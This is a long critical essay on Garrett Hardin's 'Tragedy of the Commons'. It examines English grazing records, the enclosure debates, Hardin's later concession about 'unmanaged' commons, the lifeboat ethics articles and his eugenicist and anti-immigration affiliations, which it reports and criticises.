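Court rolls record many people who broke the rules. At Newby, jurors reported the tenants of Southerscales for exceeding their stint in 1543, and similar cases followed later in the century. Historians on either side can cite a fine for overstocking, because it shows both that somebody took too much and that somebody else tried to stop him. The rolls do not record how many offenders escaped notice, so historians cannot tell from them whether overstocking or effective enforcement was more typical.

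Cox names "widespread abuse of the rules" as one reason for the decline of the commons, along with land reform and the industrial revolution. Later writers who cite her title against Hardin tend to leave this out. The abuse means that the rules could fail on a large scale, though it does not contradict her view that the system worked for a long time. Blith's complaint is less damaging to that view because it concerned commons without limits.

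In a summary adapted from Ian Whyte's review of De Moor and colleagues' volume, the Environment & Society Portal acknowledges that many commons may have been mismanaged and overgrazed just before enclosure. One plausible reason is that neighbours who expected a pasture to be divided up the next year had little to lose by breaking the grazing rules. If so, the worst overgrazing may have been partly a result of the coming enclosure, and observers could easily have mistaken the overgrazing for the cause of enclosure.

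The closest thing to Hardin's pasture in these records may be a meadow at Doncaster. French (2019), in *… a great hurt to many, and of advantage to very few*, a study of commons belonging to English towns, reports that the town's freemen could graze its 61 acres without any limit on numbers. In 1835 the grass was said to last barely a week or ten days. Access was restricted to the freemen, so the meadow was not open to all, but their animals plainly grazed it bare. Presumably the grass grew back, since the animals had some to eat the following year. The meadow therefore resembled the overgrazed commons Lloyd described, but it did not suffer the ruin Hardin predicted.

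There was more lasting damage at Newby, caused by turf cutting rather than grazing. People sold the turf they cut from the moor or burned it to make ash for their own fields. Stints could not prevent this because they limited only the number of sheep. The court repeated its order against taking soil, stone and turf almost every year from 1775 to 1784, which suggests that the order was not working. In 1822 the lords of the manor complained that tenants had destroyed a considerable part of Newby Moor by stripping and burning its surface. The lords were in dispute with the tenants over rights to the turf, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But the tenants' own jury complained of "great injury" to the common in 1830.

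Overgrazing has also caused ecological damage on upland commons more recently. History & Policy (2011) describes efforts to repair it and explains that the Commons Act 2006 provided for new local councils to regulate the land. By then the manor courts had been gone for decades. A common can evidently last for centuries and still be overgrazed when the arrangements for managing it lapse or become inadequate.

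### Which commons left records

Historians know most about commons with active courts, careful clerks and families who kept their papers, and these may well have been the better-run ones. A village that never agreed on a stint would leave no stinting agreement, and a common that failed early might have become private fields before anyone wrote much about it. *Enclosing the English Commons* notes that the records are inconsistent, many enclosures rested on informal understandings and many of the details are lost. Scales Moor would look like a simple success if the record of its failed 1810 agreement had been lost.

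The records are also biased in the other direction. Courts wrote down offences and had no reason to record the farmers who kept to their limits. People went to the royal courts when they were angry, and some alleged a riot only because it helped to get the case heard. Advocates of enclosure also published many complaints about commons. So the surviving records probably exaggerate both how well villages were organised and how much they quarrelled.

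The 1591 survey avoids part of this problem. Its jurors reported on the manors of a single large estate, whether or not the commons were well run, and 24 of the 29 manors with information had a stint of some kind. This is good evidence that stints were normal in southern England by then, at least on a royal estate. Clark and Clark's sample of charity land is useful for the same reason, since charities did not choose their land for the quality of its grazing rules. But neither source records how many animals grazed or describes the grass.

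Healey concludes that nobody can be certain how well regulation worked, though the long life of many commons suggests that it could succeed. That seems about right. The survival of a common for three hundred years shows that sharing doesn't always destroy a pasture, but we can't tell from it how many others failed, or how much better the surviving ones might have done with fewer animals.

### Whether the commons were efficient or fair

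French argues that town commons lasted because they suited the people in charge rather than because they were good for everyone. He contrasts this view with Ostrom's theory, in which users maintain their rules as long as the benefits outweigh those of unregulated use. He draws on the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, who argues that common lands may have survived because they gave village elites large shares of a limited product.

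French estimates that about 170 English towns had common land. He argues that they avoided Hardin's tragedy simply by excluding most residents from the commons. Nottingham had 2,295 resident freemen with common rights in 1831, out of a population of 50,220. That population includes children, so the share of households with a right was higher than the share of individuals, but it would still have been less than a quarter if households averaged five people.

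Town councils used grazing fees in different ways. In Sudbury, Suffolk, during hard years between 1710 and 1714, the corporation raised the charge for keeping two animals faster than the charge for keeping one. This favoured people with a single cow, and between 125 and 135 people grazed about 150 animals. In Southwold, also in Suffolk, the fee per head of cattle rose almost tenfold between 1813 and 1828, from 1s 3d to 12s, as the town used the money for poor relief and its debts. Both councils controlled access by price, but Southwold's fee increases had little to do with the condition of the pasture.

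Research by the historian Maïka De Keyzer suggests that the same institution could produce very different results. In the Campine, a sandy region of the southern Netherlands, power was fairly evenly balanced and many people kept access to the commons. In Norfolk, lords used the system to their advantage after the Black Death without changing its rules. In part of Schleswig-Holstein, in what is now northern Germany, the richer peasants rewrote the rules to restrict or exclude labourers and smallholders.

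English villages also used grazing rules against the poor. In 1542 Great Horwood in Buckinghamshire limited each cottager to two cattle, a mare and a calf, and in the same decade Millom in Cumberland barred lodgers and squatters from grazing any animals. These rules protected the pasture by limiting or denying grazing to the people who had least. Some villages did reserve certain rights for the poor, especially the right to gather grain left after the harvest.

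A pasture can therefore be conserved without being shared fairly. Defenders of the commons are right that villagers could manage a shared pasture, but in many cases they managed it for the benefit of a minority.

### Why the commons ended

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landowners usually enclosed commons through an act of Parliament. People who owned common rights received land in exchange. Tenants who rented a house with common rights did not own those rights, so their landlord received the compensation.

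Supporters of enclosure said it made farming more productive. A farmer with his own fenced field could choose his crops and breed his animals without his neighbours' agreement, and rents often rose sharply afterwards. Historians now accept this argument less readily than they once did. *From Historical Institution to pars pro toto* (2023) dates the challenge to the 1970s and 1980s, and cites Robert Allen and Deirdre McCloskey among those who found common farming compatible with economic rationality. McCloskey explained scattered strips as insurance, since hail or flooding would seldom hit all of a farmer's land at once. Allen compared open and enclosed farms in eighteenth-century surveys and concluded that enclosure mainly transferred income from farmers to landlords.

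The rise in rents is hard to interpret because a landlord could charge more either when the land produced more or when he took a larger share of what it had always produced. Blith's estimate that enclosure could more than triple the value of a pasture has the same weakness, because it measures what the land was worth to its owner.

Landlords had the power to enclose land. The Statute of Merton of 1235 allowed a lord to enclose part of the waste if he left enough pasture for his free tenants. Between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, many landowners turned arable fields over to sheep. Fairlie argues that an unscrupulous landowner had more to gain by persuading others that common ownership was inefficient than by keeping a huge herd of starving cattle, and that the more animals he crowded onto the common, the worse the system looked. This account of the incentives is reasonable, but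 Fairlie offers little evidence that landowners overstocked for that purpose.

Ordinary farmers enclosed land too. Dyer found that in the thirteenth and early fourteenth centuries, tenants, alone or in groups, enclosed land more often than lords did. In the mid-eighteenth century, three owners divided South House Moor, near Ingleborough, among themselves. The lord's surveyor, who was arguing that his employer had been cheated, said the lord knew nothing about it because his stewards lived far away and hurried through the court's business.

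Historians disagree most about what enclosure did to the poor. Thompson and Neeson saw it as a serious loss that made people less independent and more reliant on wages. Shaw-Taylor replies that most labourers had no common rights to lose. They disagree partly because Neeson focused mainly on smallholders and cottagers with rights, while Shaw-Taylor counted labourers. The disagreement is also about custom. A family without a legal right might still have gathered fuel or grazed a few geese while nobody objected, and would have received no compensation for losing this. Shaw-Taylor's figures are the better guide to grazing for cows and sheep, but they cannot measure these informal uses.

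Healey thinks it possible that poor management also prepared the way for enclosure, because some villages coped badly with rising population and more commercial farming. At Walton-on-Thames in Surrey, a former servant recalled in 1611 that a common pasture had been enclosed partly because the people who kept cattle on it quarrelled and brawled. Such conflict could contribute to enclosure even where the grass had not been ruined.

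With industrialisation, the population of towns in the West Riding of Yorkshire and the north Midlands grew very fast after 1760, and manorial government struggled to keep up. Most of the newcomers had no common rights, so when local landowners pushed through the enclosure of 2,634 acres at Wakefield between 1793 and 1805, they took grazing from only a minority of the inhabitants.

French finds that politics mattered more than farming in the larger chartered towns. The freemen had defended their commons as a privilege that went with their civic rights, including the vote. That privilege lost much of its protection once the reforms of the 1830s gave a wider middle class a say in town government. But Parliament still counted 56 boroughs with common land in 1870, and in 42 of them only freemen could use it.

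## Hardin's admission that he had described an unmanaged commons

In 1988 Hardin wrote that he should have called his essay "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons", and ten years later he called the omission his "weightiest mistake". He accepted that people can share a pasture without ruining it if they limit its use, as many English villagers had done, but he still predicted ruin wherever nobody sets limits. This narrower claim fits the history much better, but it becomes true by definition if a commons counts as "unmanaged" just because it failed.

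### Five publications, 1977 to 1998

In 1977 Hardin and the political economist John Baden published *Managing the Commons*, a collection whose title implies that a commons can be managed. It reprinted Lloyd and the 1968 essay alongside newer work, including one chapter by Elinor Ostrom and another she wrote with her husband Vincent. Hardin had not yet retracted anything. *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later* (Feeny, Berkes and colleagues, 1990) reports that he still saw only two solutions, either private ownership or public property with controlled rights of entry and use. In 1978 he called them private enterprise and socialism.

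Hardin made the correction after the writer John Reader criticised his theory in *New Scientist* on 8 September 1988. Reader argued that rules had restricted who could use a commons and how, and that the true commons "functioned to keep its exploitation within sustainable limits". Robin Cox quotes the passage in *Uncommon Tragedy*, a socialist critique of Hardin. Hardin replied in a letter that the magazine printed on 22 October. In 1968 he had not said how many herdsmen it took to ruin a commons. He now added the missing adjective, "unmanaged", and limited his thesis to scarce resources with more than a few users. If nobody manages them, he wrote, ruin is certain.

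Hardin gave a fuller answer to another critic, the historian Arthur McEvoy, who had complained in 1987 that "the commons myth" misrepresented how English farmers used shared land. McEvoy also described immigrant fishing communities in California that had kept tight control of their catches. In *The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons*, Hardin (1991) granted that the criticism had merit, but said that McEvoy's farmers and fishermen had managed their resources through community pressure or shame, whereas he and Lloyd had analysed resources that nobody managed. He regarded the pasture as a model, and thought that whether any actual case fitted it was a historical question "of only secondary importance".

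That is hard to accept from someone who had used the model to argue for compulsory limits on births. Anyone who bases a policy on a model has to show that the model fits the case. Hardin was more convincing when he added that the important task was to find today's unmanaged commons and work out how to manage them.

Hardin used the new title again for a 1994 note in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. In *Science* in 1998, he wrote that he had learned from "numerous criticisms" that he and Lloyd had studied only "a subset of commons", those where people feel free to help themselves.

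The critics had much more evidence by the late 1980s than in the 1970s. Feeny and colleagues found that surprisingly little careful fieldwork followed the 1968 essay, but most of the case-study volumes they list appeared between 1986 and 1989. Hardin seems to have known some of this research, since the reading list in his Econlib entry includes three books on it, one of them by Ostrom.

The pasture Hardin described in 1968 was already "open to all", so a defender could say that he later corrected only a label. But in 1968 Hardin also drew conclusions about freedom in "a commons" generally, and he never mentioned that the users of a commons might have rules.

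### The distinction between open access and common property

Two agricultural economists, Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), had explained the difference thirteen years before Hardin's letter. "Common property is not 'everybody's property'", they wrote in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*. They argued that the word "property" means nothing unless somebody can keep other people out. Co-owners of a common have equal rights to use it, and outsiders have none. Nobody owned the fish of the high seas, so economists who called them common property were contradicting themselves. They also criticised Hardin, but their main target was the fisheries economics that began with Gordon.

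Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop also had evidence from outside England. The Acholi of Uganda enforced closed seasons on hunting. In the high Alpine meadows of Switzerland, Austria and southern Bavaria, villagers still grazed their animals under arrangements that had changed little since the Middle Ages. Their most interesting evidence comes from parts of western Germany and Switzerland, where some villages divided their common woods into private lots and others did not. Most of the private lots were too small for efficient forestry and deteriorated until governments intervened, while the undivided woods became some of the best-run municipal forests. They give no figures, though, and the villages that divided their woods may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

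They thought the same principle suited modern resources. In California, everyone who pumped water from an underground basin had an equal right to it, but only within the amount the basin could safely yield. Each large user received a share based on past use, much as a grazier received a stint.

Feeny and colleagues added private property and state property to the distinction between open access and common property, which they call communal property. Under state property, the government decides who may use the resource and how much they may take. The reviewers counted a case as a success if the resource would still meet the needs of later generations, even if its users could have earned more from it.

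The reviewers agreed with Hardin that open access leads to overuse. Hunters on the open ocean depleted one whale stock after another, and on land they wiped out the passenger pigeon and almost wiped out the bison. But the reviewers found both successes and failures under private, communal and state property.

Private property failed in American oil fields where several landowners had wells above the same pool. Each pumped as fast as possible to get the oil before the neighbours did, which wasted money on extra wells and left much of the oil in the ground. Even a single owner may have reason to destroy a resource. Antarctic blue whales can replace at most about 5% of their number each year, so an owner who could earn more than 5% elsewhere would make more money by killing them all and investing the proceeds.

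State ownership failed to protect Nepal's forests. The government, alarmed by deforestation, nationalised them in 1957 but could not guard them. Villagers who had lost control of their local woods started taking what they could before others did, and the trees disappeared faster. In 1976 the government began experimenting with restoring the villages' rights.

Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey were more successful. As their numbers grew and they quarreled more, they agreed on a list of fishing sites far enough apart that the boats would not interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting positions and then rotated, so that everyone had a turn at the best sites. The system developed within 15 years. Only half of the licensed fishermen belonged to the cooperative that ran it, but all of them took part in making the rules.

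Feeny and colleagues sometimes claim more than their cases support. They write that, for communities with common property, success in excluding outsiders is "the rule rather than the exception", but they had no random sample of communities, and systems that have lasted are easier to find and study than ones that collapsed long ago. They did not need this claim to answer Hardin's 1968 paper, which did not allow for even one success like Alanya.

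Nepal is a problem for the revised thesis too. Hardin wrote as though a commons starts out unmanaged and people impose management later. In Nepal, villagers had often managed their woods already, and the government created open access by taking them over. Feeny and colleagues report that colonial rule had similar effects in sub-Saharan Africa, the Pacific islands and the salmon rivers of north-western North America.

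Ostrom had met a counterexample before Hardin wrote his essay. Her 1965 dissertation was about people who shared a groundwater basin in southern California. *‘Tragedy of the commons’ as conventional wisdom in sustainability education* (Janssen, Smith-Heisters and colleagues, 2019) describes how this research led her to doubt Hardin. The water users had serious problems, but they were not trapped. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared long-lasting arrangements, such as Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation systems, with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to have clear boundaries, rules that users could help to change, people who checked compliance, and penalties that began small. The 2009 Nobel announcement praised her for showing that people can manage local property together without privatisation or "any regulation by central authorities".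 That phrase overstates the independence of the Californians, who used the courts to settle their shares. Her work shows that users can govern a resource themselves, often with some help from the state.

### What Hardin conceded and what he kept

Hardin made his clearest concession in the Econlib entry, where he wrote that stinting had saved some of England's common pastures from ruin. He also accepted that an unmanaged commons can work well when there is plenty for everyone, as there was for the first American frontiersmen who hunted game. But in the same entry he still wrote that self-interested herdsmen would ruin "the common property", although he was describing herdsmen without any rules.

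He still thought that ruin is inevitable without management. He also kept his two remedies, writing in 1998 that a managed commons "describes either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise". He wrote that either might work or fail, depending on the details.

Stinted pastures do not fit either of Hardin's categories well. He called them "the logical equivalent of socialism", but the graziers of Scales Moor set their own limit in 1842, and farmers in the area traded their grazing rights. Their arrangement was not socialism in the sense of government control. A definition that covered any set of shared rules would include golf clubs and would not help anyone choose a policy. Hardin's two categories leave out common property, which his critics had spent years documenting.

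Hardin's favourite illustration also doesn't separate the effect of private ownership from that of management. The Econlib entry begins with satellite photographs from 1974 showing a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. Investigators found a fenced private ranch there, divided into five sections, with plenty of grass. The owners moved their animals to a new section every year, so each section rested for four years between grazings. Outside the fence, where nomads grazed their herds, the plant cover was devastated. Hardin thought that private ownership explained the difference, but the ranch also had a fence and a rule about resting the grass. A group of herders that could exclude others could have adopted the same rule. Robin Cox blames increased overgrazing in the Sahel on the weakening of communal institutions, but gives no figures.

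Hardin's view of human nature did not change much either. The opening chapter of the National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) identifies strict self-interest as the assumption beneath his analysis, and contrasts it with an older view in sociology and anthropology that people also consider the good of the group. In 1991 Hardin called self-seeking "something of a biological constant", adding only that shame could restrain it in a small enough group.

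### Hutterites and the limit of 150

Hardin took this idea from the Hutterites, a Christian community in North America whose members live in farming colonies. Each person does as much work as seems reasonable and takes what they need from the common stores. Hardin believed that this works only in colonies of about 60 to 150 people. Smaller colonies cannot farm efficiently. In larger ones, people no longer feel enough shame, because shame depends on meeting face to face. A few members begin to shirk and benefit from it, others envy them, and the habit spreads. He called 150 the "Hutterite Limit" and thought that bigger groups needed formal government.

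Hardin also used the Hutterites to answer McEvoy's complaint that the herdsmen in Hardin's pasture never seem to talk to one another. Hutterites lead a close communal life, he argued, and still have shirkers. He relied on a 1972 article by Baden and Richard Stroup, who reported that Hutterites joke about the "drones" in every colony, especially other people's colonies, and that the number of drones grows faster than the colony does. The passage Hardin quoted is evidence of what Hutterites believed, but it contains no measure of how much anyone worked. It also concerns people doing too little work, as in Lloyd's example of the partners, whereas a herdsman is tempted to take too much grass.

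The sizes of Hutterite colonies are better documented, because a colony that grows too large splits. Alberti (2014), in *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, uses records of these splits and finds that they usually happen at 150 to 175 people. Of the first 37 splits he lists, 28 happened in colonies of more than 150 members. The average size was about 167 and the largest was 202. Hardin was therefore roughly right about the size at which Hutterites divide, but many colonies passed his limit before dividing.

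Alberti's statistical model gives a lower critical size, 127. But he compared colonies about to split with colonies that had just split, most of which had between 65 and 105 members. The best dividing line between the two groups was bound to fall between their typical sizes, whether or not people found it harder to cooperate at that point.

A split does not prove that shame had stopped working. Peaceful Societies (2005) explains that the colony buys new land and prepares for half of its members to move there, so the timing may depend on money and land as well as on behaviour. Alberti quotes a colony leader who said that in a large colony people "become strangers to one another", which supports Hardin's explanation but is one person's view.

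Other communities have lasted at larger sizes. The anthropologist Christoph Brumann gives a range of 75 to 500 members for long-lived communes. Dunbar and Sosis (2018), in *Optimising human community sizes*, found that communities of about 50, 150 and 500 people were more common than those of other sizes and lasted longer. Religion seemed to help the larger ones stay together. They could not explain why these sizes worked so well.

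Many people know the figure of 150 as "Dunbar's number", a supposed limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain. It comes from the relation between brain size and group size in other primates. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the calculation with different data and methods in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* and got "wildly different numbers". Their result weakens the case for a universal limit set by the human brain, but it does not affect the Hutterite records.

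Hardin's other evidence came from Beijing. Researchers first thought that births there were controlled in groups of two thousand people, then found that the real control took place in groups of 50 to 150. Hardin counted this as confirmation. It also suggests that thousands of people can follow a common rule if they are organised into small groups, though these groups had a powerful state behind them. Alberti mentions Kayapó villages in South America with 600 to 800 people, whose nested social divisions may explain how they stay together.

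English villages are evidence against the other half of the claim, that shame is enough in groups below 150. Only 53 houses in Weston Turville carried common rights, yet manors of that sort commonly had fines, officers and a pound for stray animals. People are probably easier to shame in a small group, but there is no good evidence that this changes sharply at 150, or that shame is usually enough by itself.

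### Whether the revised thesis can be wrong

Each condition in Hardin's corrected claim lets him explain away counterexamples. If a shared resource survives, he can say that there was no real scarcity, that the users were few, or that somebody was managing it. He used the last reply for the Hutterites. Their colonies look like unmanaged commons, he wrote for Econlib, but "appearances are deceiving", because they are managed through shame. In 1991 he said that ecologists were concerned with commons that are "truly unmanaged (or poorly managed)". This makes failures just as easy to explain, because if people call management poor whenever the resource declines, every ruined commons confirms the thesis.

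He had also begun to apply the idea of a commons to medical insurance, subsidised water projects and the American savings and loan crisis, in which the government guaranteed deposits and banks took excessive risks with them. He defined the problem as a game in which people "Commonize the Costs while Privatizing the Profits". These arrangements had officials and many rules. Hardin could reasonably criticise the rules, but it is hard to call a federal insurance scheme "unmanaged".

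The claim becomes testable if an observer describes the management before looking at the condition of the resource. The observer would record whether the users can keep outsiders out, whether there is a limit on how much each may take, whether anyone checks that they keep to it, and whether those who break it face a penalty. A pasture with none of these is unmanaged, even if its grass is in good condition. The observer also has to measure scarcity separately.

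By this test, "inevitable" is too strong. In the earlier numerical example, owners without rules wasted most of the possible profit, but the grass survived if animals cost enough to keep. Hardin could answer that true scarcity means people want to take more than the resource can replace and have the means to do it. But then his thesis is close to arithmetic, since any resource will run down if people keep taking more than grows back.

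It is uncertain whether herdsmen who overgraze an unmanaged commons will keep doing so. Feeny and colleagues identify four assumptions behind Hardin's conclusion: open access, no restraint on individuals, more demand than the resource can meet, and users who cannot change the rules. They suggest a different ending, in which the herdsmen notice several years of poor grazing, meet, and agree to keep strangers out and limit their herds. Users don't always reach such an agreement, and calling a commons "unmanaged" doesn't help predict when they will. Research on what leads users to make rules, such as Ostrom's, is more useful for that.

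Robin Cox objects more broadly that a theory about commons without rules may be irrelevant, since most commons have them. Hardin's best reply is that some of the most important shared resources really did lack rules. In 1991 he named the open ocean, where no country had authority, and the atmosphere, into which anyone could release smoke and gas. His critics agreed about both. Feeny and colleagues listed the atmosphere and many early offshore fisheries as open access, and described ozone loss and the build-up of carbon dioxide as "clearly global tragedies of the commons in the making". The theory is useful as a warning that resources like these, if they are valuable, easy to exploit and open to everyone, are likely to be seriously overused until somebody limits their use.

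Countries have not always ruined the commons they share, even with no government above them. Hardin noted that the fur seals of the Pribilof Islands, off Alaska, had prospered for nearly a century, and he credited joint management by only two countries, Russia and the United States. But the treaty that stopped the hunting of seals at sea in 1911 also included Japan and Britain. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Carbon dioxide is still accumulating. Governments face the same open atmosphere in both cases, but fossil fuels are much harder to replace than the gases in refrigerators and spray cans.

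### Whether teachers noticed the correction

The best evidence on this is a survey of American university instructors by Janssen and colleagues in March 2018, thirty years after Hardin's letter to *New Scientist*. They received answers from 250 people who taught the tragedy of the commons in courses related to sustainability.

| Statement about the tragedy of the commons | Instructors who agreed |
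|---|---|
| It illustrates the basic dilemma that arises when people share resources | 74% |
| It establishes the usefulness of property rights | 46% |
| It demonstrates that outside intervention is needed | 42% |
| It represents the foremost thinking on the commons | 35% |
| It is a useful counterpoint to case studies | 33% |
| I am not familiar with alternative theories | 10% |

Janssen and colleagues treat agreement with either the statement about outside intervention or the one about foremost thinking as a misunderstanding of current research. On that reading, a substantial minority of instructors were teaching something close to Hardin's 1968 argument. Instructors trained in the natural sciences, as Hardin was, were significantly more likely to agree with both statements than those trained in the social sciences.

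These figures are only a rough guide. Janssen and colleagues got replies from about a third of the instructors they contacted directly, but from only 5% of those on a professional mailing list. The researchers study self-governed commons, and some had worked or studied with Ostrom, so they were not neutral about what counts as a mistake. Some respondents complained that two of the questions combined separate points. Instructors who agreed that the essay "demonstrates" a need for intervention might also have meant only that Hardin argued for it. The researchers did not ask whether the instructors knew that Hardin had revised his thesis.

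Twelve respondents wrote that they assigned Ostrom's later research alongside Hardin's essay, and one called the essay "historically fully falsified". Another had learned to scorn it in graduate school, then finally read it and "thought it was pretty good". In one of the two statistical analyses, people with more recent degrees were less likely to agree that outside intervention is needed or that Hardin represents the foremost thinking.

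## Hardin's later politics and the policies argued from the essay

In 1974 Hardin extended his argument about the pasture to food aid and immigration, concluding that rich countries should not set up a world food bank and should admit almost no immigrants. He spent much of the next thirty years working with groups that opposed food aid or immigration, and he became openly hostile to ethnically mixed societies. Other people used his essay to argue for taking control of forests, fisheries and pastures away from the people who shared them. The pasture model alone supports very few of these positions.

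### Fifty seats and a hundred swimmers

Hardin published the argument twice in the autumn of 1974. *Lifeboat Ethics*, subtitled "the Case Against Helping the Poor", appeared in *Psychology Today*, and *Living on a Lifeboat* appeared in *BioScience* a month later.

Environmentalists at the time often compared the earth to a spaceship whose passengers must be frugal with limited supplies. Hardin objected that a real ship has a captain, while the world has no government that could make people comply. He instead compared each rich country to a lifeboat, with people from poorer and more crowded boats continually falling into the water and asking to come aboard. By his figures, about a third of the world's people lived in rich countries, with an average income of around $3,000 a year, compared with $200 for everyone else.

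In Hardin's example, a lifeboat holds 50 people and has room for 10 more, and 100 people are swimming around it. If the passengers take everyone, 150 people are in a boat built for 60, and they all drown. If they take ten, the boat has no safety margin against crop disease or bad weather, and somebody has to choose the ten. Hardin recommended taking nobody and guarding against boarding parties. He granted that this was unjust. Passengers who felt guilty could give up their seats, but the swimmers who replaced them would not feel guilty, so the boat would gradually lose the people who had a conscience. He had made much the same argument in 1968 about appeals to have small families.

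Hardin then took births into account. The United States had 210 million people, and its population was growing by 0.8% a year. He imagined a second group of 210 million people in Colombia, Ecuador, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Venezuela, growing by 3.3% a year. After 87 years at those rates, there would be 420 million Americans and 3,540 million people in the second group, so each American would share with more than eight people instead of one.

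Hardin applied this to a proposal for a world food bank, which the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had backed. Countries would put in grain according to their means and take it out according to their needs. Hardin called this a commons, because a government that could always draw on the bank would have little reason to store grain in good years. He thought that famine normally brings a population back down to what its land can support, and that imported food would prevent this. He compared the food to the pawl of a ratchet, the catch that lets a wheel turn only one way. Each rescue, he argued, would leave more people to feed in the next crisis, until the system collapsed.

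In his view, immigration did similar damage to the rich countries by moving people to the food. He put its share of American population growth at 19% to 37%, depending on how many people entered illegally. He would make exceptions for some refugees if the country counted them against a national limit on births. If it normally allowed 1.5 million births a year and took in 100,000 refugees, it would allow 1.4 million births the following year. The refugees might be allowed fewer births than everyone else. Would-be parents would bear most of the burden, so he thought it fair to restrict who could vote on admissions.

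### Objections to the lifeboat

Hardin's lifeboat example supports his argument less than it seems to. The boat can hold 60 people, so taking ten swimmers aboard would fill its ten empty seats and save ten lives. The need for a safety margin is a reason for caution, but Hardin did not show that all ten seats had to stay empty.

Seats in the lifeboat are also a bad measure of what poor countries were asking for. By Hardin's figures, the 50 passengers have a combined income of $150,000 and the 100 swimmers have $20,000, so the passengers could double the swimmers' incomes by giving up about 13% of their own. Actual food aid was far smaller. Hardin complained that the United States had spent $7.9 billion on its Food for Peace programme between 1960 and 1970, which was about four dollars a year for each American.

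Hardin could answer that the number of swimmers keeps doubling. His conclusion therefore depends on the ratchet, which works only if food aid fails to lower birth rates. William Murdoch and Allan Oaten, two biologists at his university, disputed that premise in *BioScience* in 1975. They argued that parents have fewer children once they have enough food, basic health care and some confidence in the future, and that well-directed aid can help provide all three. Hardin had already dismissed the idea that development lowers birth rates, writing that foreign aid had "produced no indubitable instance" of it.

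In his lifeboat metaphor, Hardin also treats hunger as a shortage of food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a severe famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had put labourers out of work, and they could not afford the rice that was available.

### What happened to the countries in the water

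Many people who thought like Hardin had given up on India. As Quiggin recalls, the brothers William and Paul Paddock wanted a policy of "triage", cutting off aid at once to countries they thought would starve anyway. Their 1967 book *Famine, 1975!* put India, Egypt and Haiti in this group. The American government did not take this advice. When famine struck the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, the United States sent a huge amount of food, partly, Locher notes, to regain influence over a country that was acting more and more independently.

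Hardin expected India's population to double from 600 million to 1,200 million by 2001, and he doubted that the new varieties of wheat and rice could raise food production. The 2001 census counted about 1,029 million people. India passed 1,200 million roughly ten years later and now has more than 1,400 million. But it grows about ten times as much wheat as it did in the mid-1960s, exports more rice than any other country, and has not had a mass famine since Hardin wrote. Many Indian children are still undernourished, and free electricity for pumps helps farmers in Punjab drain the groundwater they share, which is the kind of problem Hardin described. But if the United States had cut off food in the 1960s, people would have died because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

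Bangladesh is even stronger evidence against the ratchet. It received large amounts of food and other aid for decades after the 1974 famine. Women had more than six children on average then and now have about two. Family planning programmes and schooling for girls expanded in the same years, so this does not prove that aid lowered the birth rate, but aid clearly did not prevent the fall.

Hardin's seven countries together now have a little under 600 million people. If they had grown by 3.3% a year, they would now have nearly 1.2 billion. Thai women now have fewer children on average than American women, although Pakistan's population is still growing quickly. The United States has about 345 million people, somewhat more than Hardin's rate implied, and immigration accounts for much of its growth.

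Not every country on the Paddocks' list has done as well as India. Egypt relies heavily on imported wheat, and Haiti is in a severe hunger crisis, though gang violence and the collapse of its government are major causes.

### Eugenics, immigration and race

Hardin's politics predated the essay. In his 1950 biology textbook he argued that intelligence was hereditary and that the least able people were having the most children. According to Locher, he supported sterilising the "feeble minded", which California and some other states were already doing, and looked for ways to persuade well-educated people to have larger families. He is on the American Eugenics Society's published membership list for 1956, and its journal lists him as a director from 1971 to 1974. By then the society had adopted a more neutral name.

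Hardin left Planned Parenthood after the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973. He thought the organisation had become more interested in people's control over their own bodies than in the size of the population. He joined the Environmental Fund, which campaigned against food aid, and then the Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR), which the activist John Tanton had founded in the late 1970s to campaign for limits on immigration. Hardin helped to lead FAIR from the mid-1980s until 1996 and was on its board of advisers again in the early 2000s. In 1995 FAIR published his book *The Immigration Dilemma*, subtitled "Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons". *The Social Contract*, an anti-immigration journal that Tanton had also founded, reprinted "Living on a Lifeboat" in 2001.

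Locher finds that Hardin hardly ever wrote about race. But Distillations quotes him as saying "a multiethnic society is insanity" and reports that he wanted to separate nations by ethnicity and religion.

In December 1994 Hardin was one of 52 academics who signed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement in the *Wall Street Journal*. It defended research that critics of *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class, had attacked. The signatories wrote that black Americans scored lower on average than white Americans on IQ tests and that the tests were not biased against them. They thought heredity might explain part of the gap, but said that nobody had a definitive answer. The statement did not recommend any policy, so it is better evidence of Hardin's beliefs about group differences than of the policies he wanted.

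### Critics and defenders

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation that tracks extremist groups, classifies Hardin as a white nationalist. According to its profile, *Garrett Hardin*, he used his fame as a scientist to make nativism look respectable. The SPLC also reports that he co-founded the Environmental Fund and Californians for Population Stabilization, and sat on the boards of FAIR and the Social Contract Press, which the SPLC also calls white nationalist. The SPLC is an advocacy organisation, but Locher's archival work independently supports much of what it reports about Hardin's affiliations.

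The political scientist Matto Mildenberger, who taught at Hardin's old university, brought the charge to a wider audience in a *Scientific American* blog post, *The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Commons* (2019). He called Hardin "a racist, eugenicist, nativist and Islamophobe", but conceded that an idea's racist origins "should not automatically condemn its merits". He rejected the idea itself because real commons had rules, as Cox and Ostrom had shown. He also denied that climate change is a tragedy of the commons, and blamed the fossil fuel interests that had blocked laws to limit emissions.

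Mildenberger exaggerates in places. He writes that Hardin wanted the rich to throw the poor overboard, when Hardin wanted to keep them from boarding. He also says that Hardin wrote "at length" about the benefits of letting the children of improvident parents starve, but this was one hypothetical in a short passage on why family size concerns the public. Mildenberger's argument about climate explains well why governments were slow to act, but it doesn't show that Hardin's model fails there, because companies that profit from an atmosphere open to everyone have a strong incentive to lobby to keep it open.

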